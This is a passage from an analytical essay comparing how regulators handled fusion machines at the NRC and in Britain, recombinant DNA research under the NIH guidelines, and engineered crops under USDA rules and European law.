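The committee of the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors may have been too confident about the states' abilities. It told the commissioners that states might need more people but not new technical capabilities. Yet in a presentation on fusion, it listed "staff training and knowledge" among the licensing challenges. Another challenge it listed was the criteria for judging an applicant's estimate of the largest dose to people offsite, and much of the safety case for fusion under Part 30 depends on that estimate.

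Still, the states' support makes it hard to say that only the industry wanted the decision. The American Nuclear Society's *Conversation advancing in U.S. on fusion energy regulation* describes a discussion in which Wisconsin's representatives, NRC staff, Commonwealth and Helion all said that every commercial project then envisioned fit under Part 30.

### Congress changes the definition

In the ADVANCE Act, which became law on 9 July 2024, Congress dropped, for fusion machines only, the condition that accelerator-made material must be produced for a commercial, medical or research use. Anything that a fusion machine makes radioactive now counts.

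The drafters did this by adding the words "including by use of a fusion machine" to the existing clause on accelerators. The NRC concludes that fusion machines are now a subset of particle accelerators "for the purposes of the [Atomic Energy Act's] definition of byproduct material." This is narrower than saying a fusion machine is an accelerator for every legal purpose.

Congress also told the NRC to study how it might license mass-produced fusion machines. This mattered to Helion, which expects to build generators in factories from the early 2030s and wants a faster process than licensing each site separately. For the study, the NRC consulted the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves an aircraft design once and then lets the maker build many copies. The NRC reported to Congress in July 2025.

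### A dispute over three words

The industry wanted the NRC's own definition of "particle accelerator" to mention fusion. At a public meeting in July 2023, the association proposed adding three words, "including fusion machines", and leaving the rest of the definition almost unchanged. By May 2024 the staff had drafted a version that clearly referred to fusion, but the association told the NRC that the industry wording was clearer and changed less. Three weeks after the ADVANCE Act became law, Helion also asked for a direct statement that accelerators include fusion machines, in its letter *Limited-scope Rulemaking on the Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2024).

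Two weeks later, the staff proposed the opposite in a new draft, which said that the term "does not include fusion machines". They apparently wanted to stop applicants from mixing up the requirements for fusion with those for ordinary accelerators.

The Fusion Industry Association objected in a letter of 13 September, *NRC Proposed Definition of Particle Accelerator* (2024). It argued that the draft could conflict with the new statute and expose the rule to lawsuits. It also pointed out that states had registered every existing fusion research machine as a particle accelerator, so the new wording would unsettle licences already in force.

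In the same letter, the association proposed a second change, to the emergency planning requirement in Part 30. Under that requirement, anyone who wants to hold more than a listed amount of unsealed radioactive material must either show that a release would give nobody offsite more than 1 rem or submit an emergency plan. The association proposed to begin the paragraph with a phrase limiting it to applications for "particle accelerators that are not fusion machines". Read literally, this would have exempted fusion machines from the requirement altogether. The association presented the change as a way to direct fusion applicants to their own paragraph of the rules and may not have intended the wider effect. But in the NRC's 2026 proposal, the fusion paragraph would require emergency procedures but not a dose calculation.

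The staff sent a draft rule to the commissioners on 11 December 2024. Three weeks later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) told the association that the staff's recommendation "does not directly match" the approach it had advocated. But the staff had included the industry's wording among the options. On 29 January, the Fusion Industry Association (2025) wrote to Wright, by then the NRC's chairman, and urged him to choose that option. It cited *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

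The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fusion Machine Rulemaking Status* (2026) lists four letters from outside the agency among the rule's supporting documents: two from the association, one from Helion and one from the Organization of Agreement States, which represents the state regulators. Helion and the states' organization both wrote to the commissioners on 3 February. According to the NRC, the states' organization also surveyed its members and met with the agency, whose staff gave the commissioners a summary of the results.

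The commissioners published the proposed rule on 26 February 2026 with the industry's definition, which matches the text the association had been sending since 2023 apart from an added "(or accelerator)" and a few trivial changes. The NRC dealt with the staff's concern by explaining that guidance for ordinary accelerators would not apply to fusion. But it left the emergency requirement in place for fusion machines.

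| Request | Who asked | Result in the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Use Part 30, not reactor rules | Fusion Industry Association, 2020 | Granted |
| Add "including fusion machines" to the accelerator definition | Fusion Industry Association, from 2023 | Granted, almost word for word |
| Limit the emergency requirement to other accelerators | Fusion Industry Association, 2024 | Not granted |
| Rely on existing export controls | Helion, 2022 | Granted |
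| Drop a physical count of radioactive material twice a year | Helion, 2024 | Draft guidance allows calculation |
| Do not presume that plants harm the environment | Helion, 2024 | Report normally required, full impact statement only if warranted |

The association got the definition it wanted, but by then it mattered much less than it would have in 2022, because Congress had already classified fusion's radioactive material as byproduct material. The emergency requirement matters more for people who live near a plant. On export controls, the NRC reasoned that fusion machines do not use or make nuclear material such as plutonium, and that international inspections would begin automatically if an operator put uranium near the plasma. That partly answers Crowell's question about weapons, but only if someone notices the uranium.

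### The dissent

The draft rule of December 2024 came with an "alternative view" from two NRC staff members. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' summary, they argued that fusion power plants would generate far more power than accelerators and run at much higher temperatures, making their hazards "significantly larger". Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, urged the commissioners to take these concerns seriously "instead of simply taking the word of fusion industry lobbyists". He wanted the NRC to evaluate fusion plants from design through construction and operation. The group also complained that the 2023 decision covered radioactive materials but not the safety of operating the machines.

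That last complaint is too strong. Applicants would have to describe their shielding, access controls, radiation monitors, training and maintenance, and the NRC can demand more information or attach conditions to a licence. But Lyman has a point about design. Applicants would only have to provide "a general description of the fusion machine", and the main accident analysis that the proposal clearly requires is a calculation of offsite dose. The proposal also repeats the expectation that fusion machines will not need emergency cooling, although the advisory committee had said that this depends on the design.

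The NRC did respond to the critics on waste. The advisory committee had suggested revising the tables that classify radioactive waste, because the people who wrote them in the early 1980s had not considered fusion. The NRC said it was too early to do so because companies had not chosen or even developed many of their materials. It proposed instead that unfamiliar waste go to a disposal site that has calculated the dose to someone who accidentally digs into the waste, with a limit of 0.5 rem a year.

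### Can the NRC still change its mind?

In 2023 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to report back if a future fusion design looked sufficiently more hazardous than near-term machines. If such a design appeared now, could the NRC regulate it under the reactor rules, or would Congress have to act first?

The better reading is that the NRC could still classify fusion machines as utilization facilities. The ADVANCE Act changed the definition of byproduct material but left the definition of a utilization facility alone. A machine can be a utilization facility even if its radioactive material is byproduct material, as fission reactors show. Helion acknowledges in a footnote to *Why fusion is not “nuclear”* that the Atomic Energy Act "does leave room" for other devices that use atomic energy in ways that could affect health and safety. Congress also kept fusion machines in the 2019 law's list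 of advanced nuclear reactors, changing only the name from "fusion reactor" to "fusion machine".

The strongest argument on the other side is that Congress settled the matter when it passed the Act, a year after the NRC had chosen the byproduct rules. The association calls the Act legislative support for that choice. A company that lost its Part 30 status could make this argument in court, and after *Loper Bright* the judges would decide for themselves what Congress meant. They might well side with the NRC if it had good evidence of a serious hazard, but the case could take years.

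Reclassification would also take a new rule, and the NRC would have to consider what companies had invested under the old one. To act sooner, it could impose strict conditions on a particular licence under Part 30. The 2026 proposal relies on this power for safety features that nobody anticipated. Conditions can achieve a lot, but they don't bring the mandatory hearings or the federal liability scheme that come with a reactor licence. In an Agreement State, the state decides on the licence, not the NRC.

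The reopening clause survived the Act, but it is weak. The proposal mentions it only in the background section, and the text that would become law still doesn't require the commissioners to revisit the question. The clause is an instruction from the Commission to its own staff, and a later Commission could vote to withdraw it. The 2020 request for a permanent separation has therefore failed legally, but the separation may still become permanent in practice if nobody is required to reconsider it.

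### Licences before the final rule

Public comments on the proposal closed on 27 May 2026, and the NRC expects to finish the rule in 2027, the year of its statutory deadline. The NRC asked for advice on several unsettled points, including how much missing tritium an operator should have to report. At present an operator must immediately report the loss of one curie or more if people outside the controlled area could be exposed. An operator with 100 grams on site, or about a million curies, would therefore have to detect the loss of one part in a million, although tritium soaks into the plant's metal and is difficult to measure there. One state has exempted a licence holder from its version of the requirement, and the NRC asked whether it should raise the threshold for everyone.

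Tennessee, meanwhile, has gone ahead with its own fusion rules, which took effect in June 2026. On 31 August the state issued its first commercial fusion licence to Type One Energy, which is developing a stellarator, a machine that holds plasma in place with twisted magnetic fields. States can license fusion machines because they already have authority over byproduct material, and Power Magazine expects them to license most commercial fusion plants in the country. They would have to adopt essentially the same definition of a fusion machine as the NRC to keep the rules uniform.

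This lets the NRC learn from real machines before it finishes its rule. It also makes the choice of framework harder to reverse. In 2023 the commissioners told the staff to take existing state licences into account, and each new licence gives another company, and often a state agency, a reason to defend Part 30.

### Britain's route

Britain reached a similar result by a different route. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which runs the national fusion research programme, published a study of fusion's safety and waste in September 2021. The government consulted the public and confirmed in June 2022 that it would keep fusion out of the licensing system for nuclear sites. It reasoned that even the greatest hazard from any proposed design would be much lower than that from a fission plant. Parliament then wrote the exclusion into the Energy Act 2023. Fusion instead comes under the environmental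 regulators and the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial workplaces in general.

The British government had a clearer basis for rejecting a hybrid than the NRC did. It asked how bad the worst plausible machine could be, while the American commissioners limited their decision to "near-term" machines and left the rest for later. The study is imperfect evidence, since the authority that published it also develops fusion. The comparison with fission supports keeping fusion out of the reactor rules, but it is less useful for deciding how strict the alternative should be, because a plant can be much less dangerous than a fission reactor and still need closer supervision than a hospital or a factory.

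Parliament made its choice openly and gave companies more certainty, but it would presumably have to pass another Act to bring a dangerous design under nuclear site licensing. The NRC could probably make the equivalent change by issuing a rule, although Congress has legislated on fusion too.

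## Recombinant DNA research: rules made early and then relaxed

The United States began with light rules for fusion that it may later need to tighten, the opposite of what it had done with genetic engineering. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued strict guidelines for laboratory experiments that had not harmed anyone. By about 1982 it had lifted most of the restrictions.

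### What scientists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Bacteria keep some of their genes on plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A scientist can cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, splice in a fragment of frog DNA, and put the loop back into a bacterium, which then copies the frog DNA every time it divides. The foreign DNA usually amounts to one gene or less, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), so the result is still a bacterium.

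In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975 and spent much of the next three years on the controversy, tells this story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

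By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. In July 1974 the Academy's committee, chaired by Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that linked DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. Nobody had the power to enforce this pause, but scientists observed it.

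### The Asilomar conference

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the research. Berg had drawn up the final invitation list. The meeting's most useful idea was biological containment, which means doing the experiments in microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen if somebody got hurt, including lawsuits and control by the Labor Department. One of them, Alexander Capron, recalled in an interview with Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned that less sympathetic outsiders "would step in" if scientists did not take the lead. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement. The next morning they voted to go ahead with most experiments under safeguards. Only four or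 five people voted against, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

### How the guidelines worked

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, then made up entirely of scientists, met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. The full guidelines, which combined two scales, followed in June 1976.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
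| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows into the laboratory and not out of it |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that rarely settles in the gut |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened further, with laboratory tests to prove it |
| EK3 | The same, with tests in animals or people as well |

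The committee gave each type of experiment a level on both scales. It had no accident record to base them on, so it guessed. DNA from monkeys and apes, for example, got the strictest treatment because it might contain viruses or genes that would affect people. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that the levels were to start high and come down only if substantial evidence supported it.

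Suppose a scientist wanted to study chicken genes. The crudest method was a "shotgun" experiment, which meant chopping up all the chicken's DNA and inserting the pieces into bacteria at random. Since nobody knew what was in the pieces, the guidelines required P3 and EK2. If the scientist first purified one fragment to 99% and had evidence that it carried no harmful genes, the requirement dropped one step on either scale, to P2 and EK2 or P3 and EK1. Someone who had already done the shotgun experiment could instead pick out a single colony of bacteria, show that it was free of harmful genes, and continue at P2 and EK1.

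The same shotgun experiment with monkey DNA required either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3. By January 1977 the NIH had not certified any EK3 bacteria, so only the few P4 laboratories could do it. The guidelines also ruled out some experiments altogether, such as inserting the genes for botulinum toxin or releasing engineered organisms outdoors. (Field releases caused a separate dispute in the 1980s, which led to the Coordinated Framework of 1986.)

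Scientists estimated the hazard themselves when they applied for a grant. A committee at their university certified the laboratory, and the NIH's grant reviewers checked the estimate. The penalty for breaking the rules was loss of funding, which was a serious threat to university scientists. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH grant money after he tried unauthorised gene therapy on two patients in 1980.

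Detecting violations was harder. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again, but the NIH learned of the violation only when a reporter called.

### From frozen to quarterly

The guidelines were supposed to be reviewed at least once a year, but the NIH had not included any procedure for changing them. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were "practically frozen" for two and a half years, although he thought they clearly needed revision within six months.

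The strongest evidence for relaxing the rules concerned E. coli K-12. At Asilomar two British scientists had already presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists should have consulted specialists in infection earlier. At Asilomar one of the British scientists, Ephraim Anderson, had asked the panel on plasmids which of its members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little.

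Recombinant DNA research itself supplied another reason to relax the rules. It helped show that animal genes contain stretches of extra DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so a random piece of animal DNA will rarely make a working protein in a bacterium. The strict rules had slowed some of the research that could show whether they were needed.

NIH scientists also ran a direct test by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12. A court let the experiment go ahead in March 1978 despite a lawsuit to stop it. Mice that swallowed the living bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected, according to results published in 1979.

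The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, lowering most containment levels and exempting the safest experiments. It did not propose its general programme of risk-assessment experiments until the following April. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, had complained in 1978 that the agency was weakening the rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever", as Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* (1978). He exaggerated, given the evidence on *E. coli* K-12, but much of the case for relaxation did rest on expert judgment rather than new tests of the feared hazards.

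The first revision took nearly two years and included two published proposals, two public hearings and an environmental assessment. The new guidelines let anyone propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee met, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official made the decision. From then on the guidelines changed about every three months. Ten years after Asilomar, nearly 90% of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. It quotes an estimate that scientists had done between 100,000 and a million experiments without anyone getting even mildly ill.

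Scientists worked under strict containment before 1979, so the clean record from those years is limited evidence that the original containment levels were too high. The record after the rules were relaxed is better evidence.

### Why Congress passed no law

The guidelines did not bind companies or anyone else who worked without federal money. Members of Congress tried to close this gap, and Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977 alone. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

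The toughest bill came from Senator Edward Kennedy. It would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Scientists organised against it, and 137 delegates to a research conference signed a letter of protest. New York's governor also vetoed a restrictive state bill in the summer of 1977 after "furious lobbying" by biologists, as Xconomy recounts in *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

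Harvard would accept a federal law if it overrode stricter local ones (preemption). Harvard and two other universities formed a group called "Friends of DNA", which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Harvard's lobbyist drafted a bill at a congressman's request. Chira's *Playing to Win* quotes an aide who described the House bill of March 1978 as "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". Environmental groups lobbied against preemption, and Kennedy sided with them.

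Congress got stuck on preemption and on many amendments about procedure, with hardly any argument about laboratory safety. Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that every serious proposal would have used the NIH's own safety standards. According to Xconomy, the two House chairmen in charge of the legislation also disliked each other. In 1978 the House tried a simpler bill that would have applied the NIH standards to everyone for two years. Fredrickson endorsed it, but it failed too.

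Lobbying probably helped defeat the strictest bills, but it is hard to say how much, because the Falmouth meeting took place during the fight and gave legislators a good reason to lose interest. Scientists lobbied for lighter rules that the evidence increasingly supported, so their lobbying does not show that they captured the regulator.

### Cambridge and the companies

Harvard cared about preemption because the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted all P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and MIT in the summer of 1976. The council then appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions,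 and the council agreed in February 1977. Several other towns, along with New York State and Maryland, later made the guidelines compulsory.

The delay set back some Harvard scientists, who complained that a team in California had beaten them to a discovery. But local governments did not pass the patchwork of harsh bans that many scientists had feared.

Companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. They had reason to, since NIH approval could reassure the public and might help prevent legislation. Their main worry was trade secrets, so in 1980 the NIH added a section that let them register their experiments and explained how the agency would protect confidential information. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees. Companies also asked the NIH to approve production of insulin and other proteins in volumes above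 10 litres, which the guidelines restricted.

This worked well with companies that wanted approval, but others could ignore the guidelines unless a local law applied or they needed a licence for their product.

### Did the scientists keep too much control?

Critics objected to Asilomar while it was still going on. Science for the People, a watchdog group that included prominent geneticists, circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Kennedy complained that the participants were making public policy in private, according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH would be regulating research it also funded.

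The organisers had also kept the agenda narrow, concentrating on whether experiments might make people ill and leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Commercial control was already an issue, since two of the technique's inventors had applied for a patent in 1974.

People were still arguing about the Asilomar conference's legacy at its fiftieth anniversary. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that its real legacy is a model in which scientists govern themselves, more than the specific rules it produced. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, says some people see Asilomar as a model, others think it needlessly harmed science, and others find it elitist.

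The critics' case is fairly weak on laboratory safety. The Cambridge board had no stake in the research and reached almost the same conclusion as the NIH. If anything, the narrow guest list seems to have made the rules too strict, because people who knew more about infection would have worried less about K-12. The NIH also became more open over time. It held public hearings, and from the end of 1978 at least six of the advisory committee's 25 voting members had to come from fields such as law, ethics and public health.

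The critics have a stronger case about the questions that Asilomar left out. A committee can determine whether K-12 survives in the gut, but that doesn't settle who should own an engineered organism or whether anyone should alter human genes. The advisory committee did consider human gene therapy publicly in the 1980s, and it could do so partly because its members had a good record on safety. That record is a reason to trust their technical judgment, but not to leave the ethical decision to them.

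### Would a law have been harder to relax?

Fredrickson chose guidelines over regulations partly because they would be easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. But the guidelines barely changed in 1977 and changed every few months in 1980, although their legal status was the same in both years. The main difference was the revision procedure. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, who served on the advisory committee, suspects that the lack of a revision procedure did more harm than the initial strictness. He estimates that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

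A statute might have been flexible too. The 1978 House bill would have expired after two years and let the health secretary exempt harmless experiments by a simple order. Kennedy's commission would probably have been harder to abolish, since it would have had its own staff, inspectors and licences.

The rules were probably relaxed more because no accident had occurred than because of their legal form. The scientists who had to follow the rules wanted them relaxed and had a large influence on the decision. No industry had an interest in keeping P3 laboratories compulsory. Rules are about as easy to relax under these conditions as they ever are, but relaxation still took two and a half years to begin.

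The NIH never tested whether it could tighten the rules as quickly as it had relaxed them. If an engineered bacterium had made laboratory workers ill in 1980, the agency could have cut off grants to universities within weeks, but it could only have asked companies to stop. Congress had already tried for two years to agree on a law that would compel them, and had failed.

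## Engineered crops: existing laws in the United States, a new law in Europe

By the early 1980s, companies and universities wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors, but the NIH guidelines dealt mainly with indoor research. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a University of California field test of "ice-minus" bacteria, which scientists had altered so that they would not help frost form on potato plants. In 1986 the Reagan administration divided the regulation of genetic engineering among laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. In 1990 the European Community instead adopted a law written specifically for genetic engineering.

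### The Coordinated Framework

In June 1986, the White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, a policy statement that divided products among agencies by use. Each agency would regulate its products under statutes it already administered. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for foods and medicines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and many microbes, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) for organisms that might harm crops.

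The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products* quotes the drafters' two main reasons for relying on existing laws. First, existing laws could protect the public sooner than a statute Congress had yet to write, and give companies more certainty. Second, engineered products had so many uses, overseen by so many agencies, that the drafters saw no single law that could cover them all. They expected to make changes later. The announcement of 20 June (Reagan Library, 1986) described the controls as "adequate for the present" and promised that officials would monitor and improve them.

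Critics soon listed gaps in the old statutes. *Enforcement of Regulations* (Rogers, Glass and colleagues, 1989) records a panel of company executives, lawyers and environmental groups debating them. Margaret Mellon of the National Wildlife Federation said the framework handled microbes and a narrow group of plants fairly well but "does not deal at all with vertebrate animals". She worried about engineered fish, because foreign fish had already driven native ones to extinction. Rebecca Goldburg of the Environmental Defense Fund complained that officials were twisting old statutes to avoid asking for a new one.

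Richard Godown, president of the Industrial Biotechnology Association, wanted agencies to fill any gaps by regulation. He said every legislator would add something to a new biotechnology bill until it became a "Christmas tree", and companies would then have to wait for courts to interpret it. A participant who summed up the discussion said people generally agreed that the scheme had gaps but disagreed about whether closing them would take an act of Congress.

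Another participant, Charles Elkins, suggested separating whether a law covers an organism from how closely an agency should review it. This could have prevented much of the later trouble. A law could cover every engineered organism, and the agency could quickly clear the safe ones in decisions that outsiders could challenge. If the law leaves out a whole class of organisms, nobody has to make an accountable decision about any of them.

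### The plant-pest trigger

USDA relied on the Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957, which Congress had passed to control organisms that damage plants. A maize plant is not a pest in any ordinary sense. In 1987 the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) nevertheless brought engineered crops under the Act, by looking at how developers had made them. The procedure, with a shortcut that APHIS added in 1993, has four steps:

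1. APHIS checks whether a plant pest supplied the new DNA, received it or carried it into the cell. If so, the crop is a "regulated article". APHIS can also regulate a crop that it has other reason to believe is a pest.
2. The developer needs a permit to plant the crop outdoors or move it between states. For crops that meet set standards, it can send APHIS a notification instead, which is quicker.
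3. To sell the crop freely, the developer petitions for "nonregulated status" and has to show that the crop does not pose a plant-pest risk.
4. If APHIS agrees, its authority over the crop as a plant pest ends.

Most early engineered crops met the test because they were made with a soil bacterium, *Agrobacterium*. It causes tumours on plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Scientists learned to remove the tumour genes and use the bacterium to deliver genes of their choice. The bacterium was still legally a plant pest, so any crop made with it was a regulated article.

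At the fourth step, APHIS cannot attach conditions to an approval, such as requiring farmers to plant the crop some distance from their neighbours' fields. In a notice issued after May 2025, APHIS cited a 2013 appeals court decision that it had "no jurisdiction to continue regulating the crop" once it had found that the crop was not a pest. It concluded that environmental reviews of these petitions were pointless, since it could not act on the results, and stopped doing them.

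Goldburg had identified the basic flaw by 1989. She said the disarmed bacterium was harmless, so USDA was in effect regulating the use of recombinant DNA. She gave the example of a carnation with a new flower colour, which is no more dangerous than any other carnation. She also warned that newer techniques would make rules tied to one method out of date. The White House said in 1992 that oversight should depend on a product's characteristics rather than the process that created it, but USDA kept its process-based trigger.

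### How developers avoided it

Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, engineered a creeping bentgrass for golf courses to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The bentgrass contained DNA from plant pests, so USDA regulated it. The grass spread from test plots in Oregon, and in 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty over its handling of the trials.

The company also gave Kentucky bluegrass tolerance to glyphosate, but it took the DNA from plants that were not pests and shot it into the cells with a gene gun. In July 2011 USDA told Scotts that the bluegrass was not a regulated article. It also turned down an advocacy group's request to list the grass as a noxious weed. The two grasses had the same new trait and raised the same question about spreading where people didn't want them, but their legal status differed because of where the DNA came from.

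Gene editing made the test even easier to avoid. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University, used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that makes white button mushrooms turn brown. The mushroom contained no DNA from another organism, and in April 2016 USDA told him that the rules did not cover it.

That decision is easier to defend than the one on bluegrass, because the same kind of mutation can happen by chance. But USDA did not have to ask whether the change was safe, and a plant with a more worrying edit could have passed the same test.

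### A salmon as an animal drug

AquaBounty, a Massachusetts company, used a growth-hormone gene from another salmon species to engineer an Atlantic salmon that grows about twice as fast as usual. As Mellon had said, the framework had no obvious place for such an animal. The FDA decided to regulate the inserted DNA as a veterinary drug, because the legal definition of a drug includes articles intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body.

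AquaBounty first approached the FDA about its engineered salmon in the 1990s and got approval in November 2015. Under drug law, the agency mainly had to decide whether the added DNA was safe for the fish, whether the fish was safe to eat, and whether it really grew faster. Many critics were more worried that the salmon would escape and harm wild populations. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had not properly analysed what would happen if they did, but he left the approval in place. AquaBounty announced in December 2024 that it would stop farming fish.

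So one company could sell a weedkiller-resistant grass without USDA review, while another company's salmon spent about two decades in a review designed for medicines, even though no official had decided that the salmon was more dangerous than the grass.

### Twenty years of attempted repair

The Plant Protection Act of 2000 gave USDA a better basis for regulating engineered crops. It lets the department restrict noxious weeds, defined broadly enough to include plants that damage crops, public health or the environment. In January 2004, APHIS announced that it was considering making weediness a second trigger for review. If it had done so, it could have reviewed the bluegrass regardless of how Scotts had made it.

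According to Judge Donato's 2024 decision in *Nat'l Family Farm Coal. v. Vilsack*, APHIS proposed a rule with the weed trigger in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. By then it was also under pressure from the department's auditors, who had complained in 2005 and again in 2015 that it was not using its new powers.

Congress had wanted changes too, after engineered plants were found where they were not allowed. In the best-known case, in 2006, traces of an unapproved Bayer rice appeared in the American rice supply. Foreign buyers cut their imports, and Bayer later agreed to pay farmers $750 million. There was no evidence that the rice had harmed people or other plants. The harm was financial, so a test for plant pests had little to do with it. In 2008 Congress told APHIS to improve its record-keeping and its control of accidental releases.

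APHIS tried again in January 2017, proposing to review engineered plants for weediness but exempt those that breeders could have produced by conventional methods. It explained that the old definition covered some harmless plants and missed some risky ones. It received only 203 comments this time, but some commenters said the rule would hinder innovation, and APHIS withdrew the proposal in November with a one-page notice.

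The third attempt became law in May 2020 as the SECURE rule, which APHIS described as the first comprehensive revision since 1987. It kept the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could have produced. Other plants were exempt if APHIS had already found the same combination of species, trait and "mechanism of action" to be safe. The mechanism of action is the biochemical process by which the new gene produces the trait. This approach was close to the product-based trigger that Goldburg had wanted.

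But APHIS had dropped the weed trigger. In 2017 it had written that checking plants only for pest risk was "not sufficient to properly identify all risks". In 2020 it said its weed rules had worked well and it saw no basis for overhauling them. Farm, food-safety and environmental groups sued, and APHIS had to explain its 2017 findings.

Donato vacated the rule on 2 December 2024. He believed the department had shirked its duties, according to FERN's *Judge overturns USDA rule on genetically engineered plants*. The National Law Review's *District Court Grants Summary Judgment in Part to Plaintiffs* (2024) notes that his order applied only from then on, so it did not undo what APHIS had already cleared. On 16 June 2025, APHIS restored the old wording to the federal code in *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025).

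The 2017 proposal was probably the best of the three, since it would have exempted low-risk plants and closed the gap that left the bluegrass unregulated. But developers opposed a new trigger for regulation, and environmental groups objected to the exemptions. APHIS dropped the proposal after complaints about its effect on innovation, then later adopted a version closer to what developers wanted and lost in court.

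### The American position in late 2026

USDA may now go further than the SECURE rule did. In May 2026, its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked for comments on whether the agency should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all. USDA said that decades of reviews had not revealed a distinct set of risks from engineered plants and microbes. One option is to drop the special rules, known as Part 340, and rely on Part 330, which covers plant pests in general. An engineered maize plant would then presumably need a permit only if it was actually a pest, so most field trials could go ahead without one.

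USDA's experience is good evidence about plant-pest risk, but weaker evidence about weeds and about trade losses like those from the Bayer rice. A comment posted by the Weed Science Society of America, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), urged USDA to keep Part 340 until the officials who run Part 330 have a comparable system. An agricultural biotechnology coalition that includes NASDA, the association of state agriculture departments, asked USDA to protect export markets and coordinate its reforms with the EPA and FDA.

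For now, the trigger from 1987 still applies. On 9 November 2026, APHIS announced a petition from the seed company Pioneer for an insect-resistant maize (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). In its draft assessment, the agency concluded that the maize was unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than ordinary maize.

### Europe's law on engineered organisms

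Directive 90/220, which the European Community adopted in April 1990, had a much simpler trigger. It covered any organism whose genetic material had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". The developer had to assess the environmental risks and get consent before releasing the organism. When a company wanted to sell a product, every member state took part in the decision, and a state could provisionally ban an approved product if it had reason to think the product was dangerous.

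This process-based trigger covered engineered organisms such as bluegrass and salmon. It exempted one older group of methods, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and look for useful random mutations. Europe had the broad coverage that Elkins recommended, but not his quick process for releasing low-risk products from regulation.

The approval system broke down within a decade. Ships carrying engineered American soya reached Europe in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. Greenpeace campaigned against the imports, French farmers destroyed engineered crops, and supermarkets removed engineered ingredients from their own brands. Approvals stopped in 1998. The following year, five governments said they would block new approvals until the rules were stricter.

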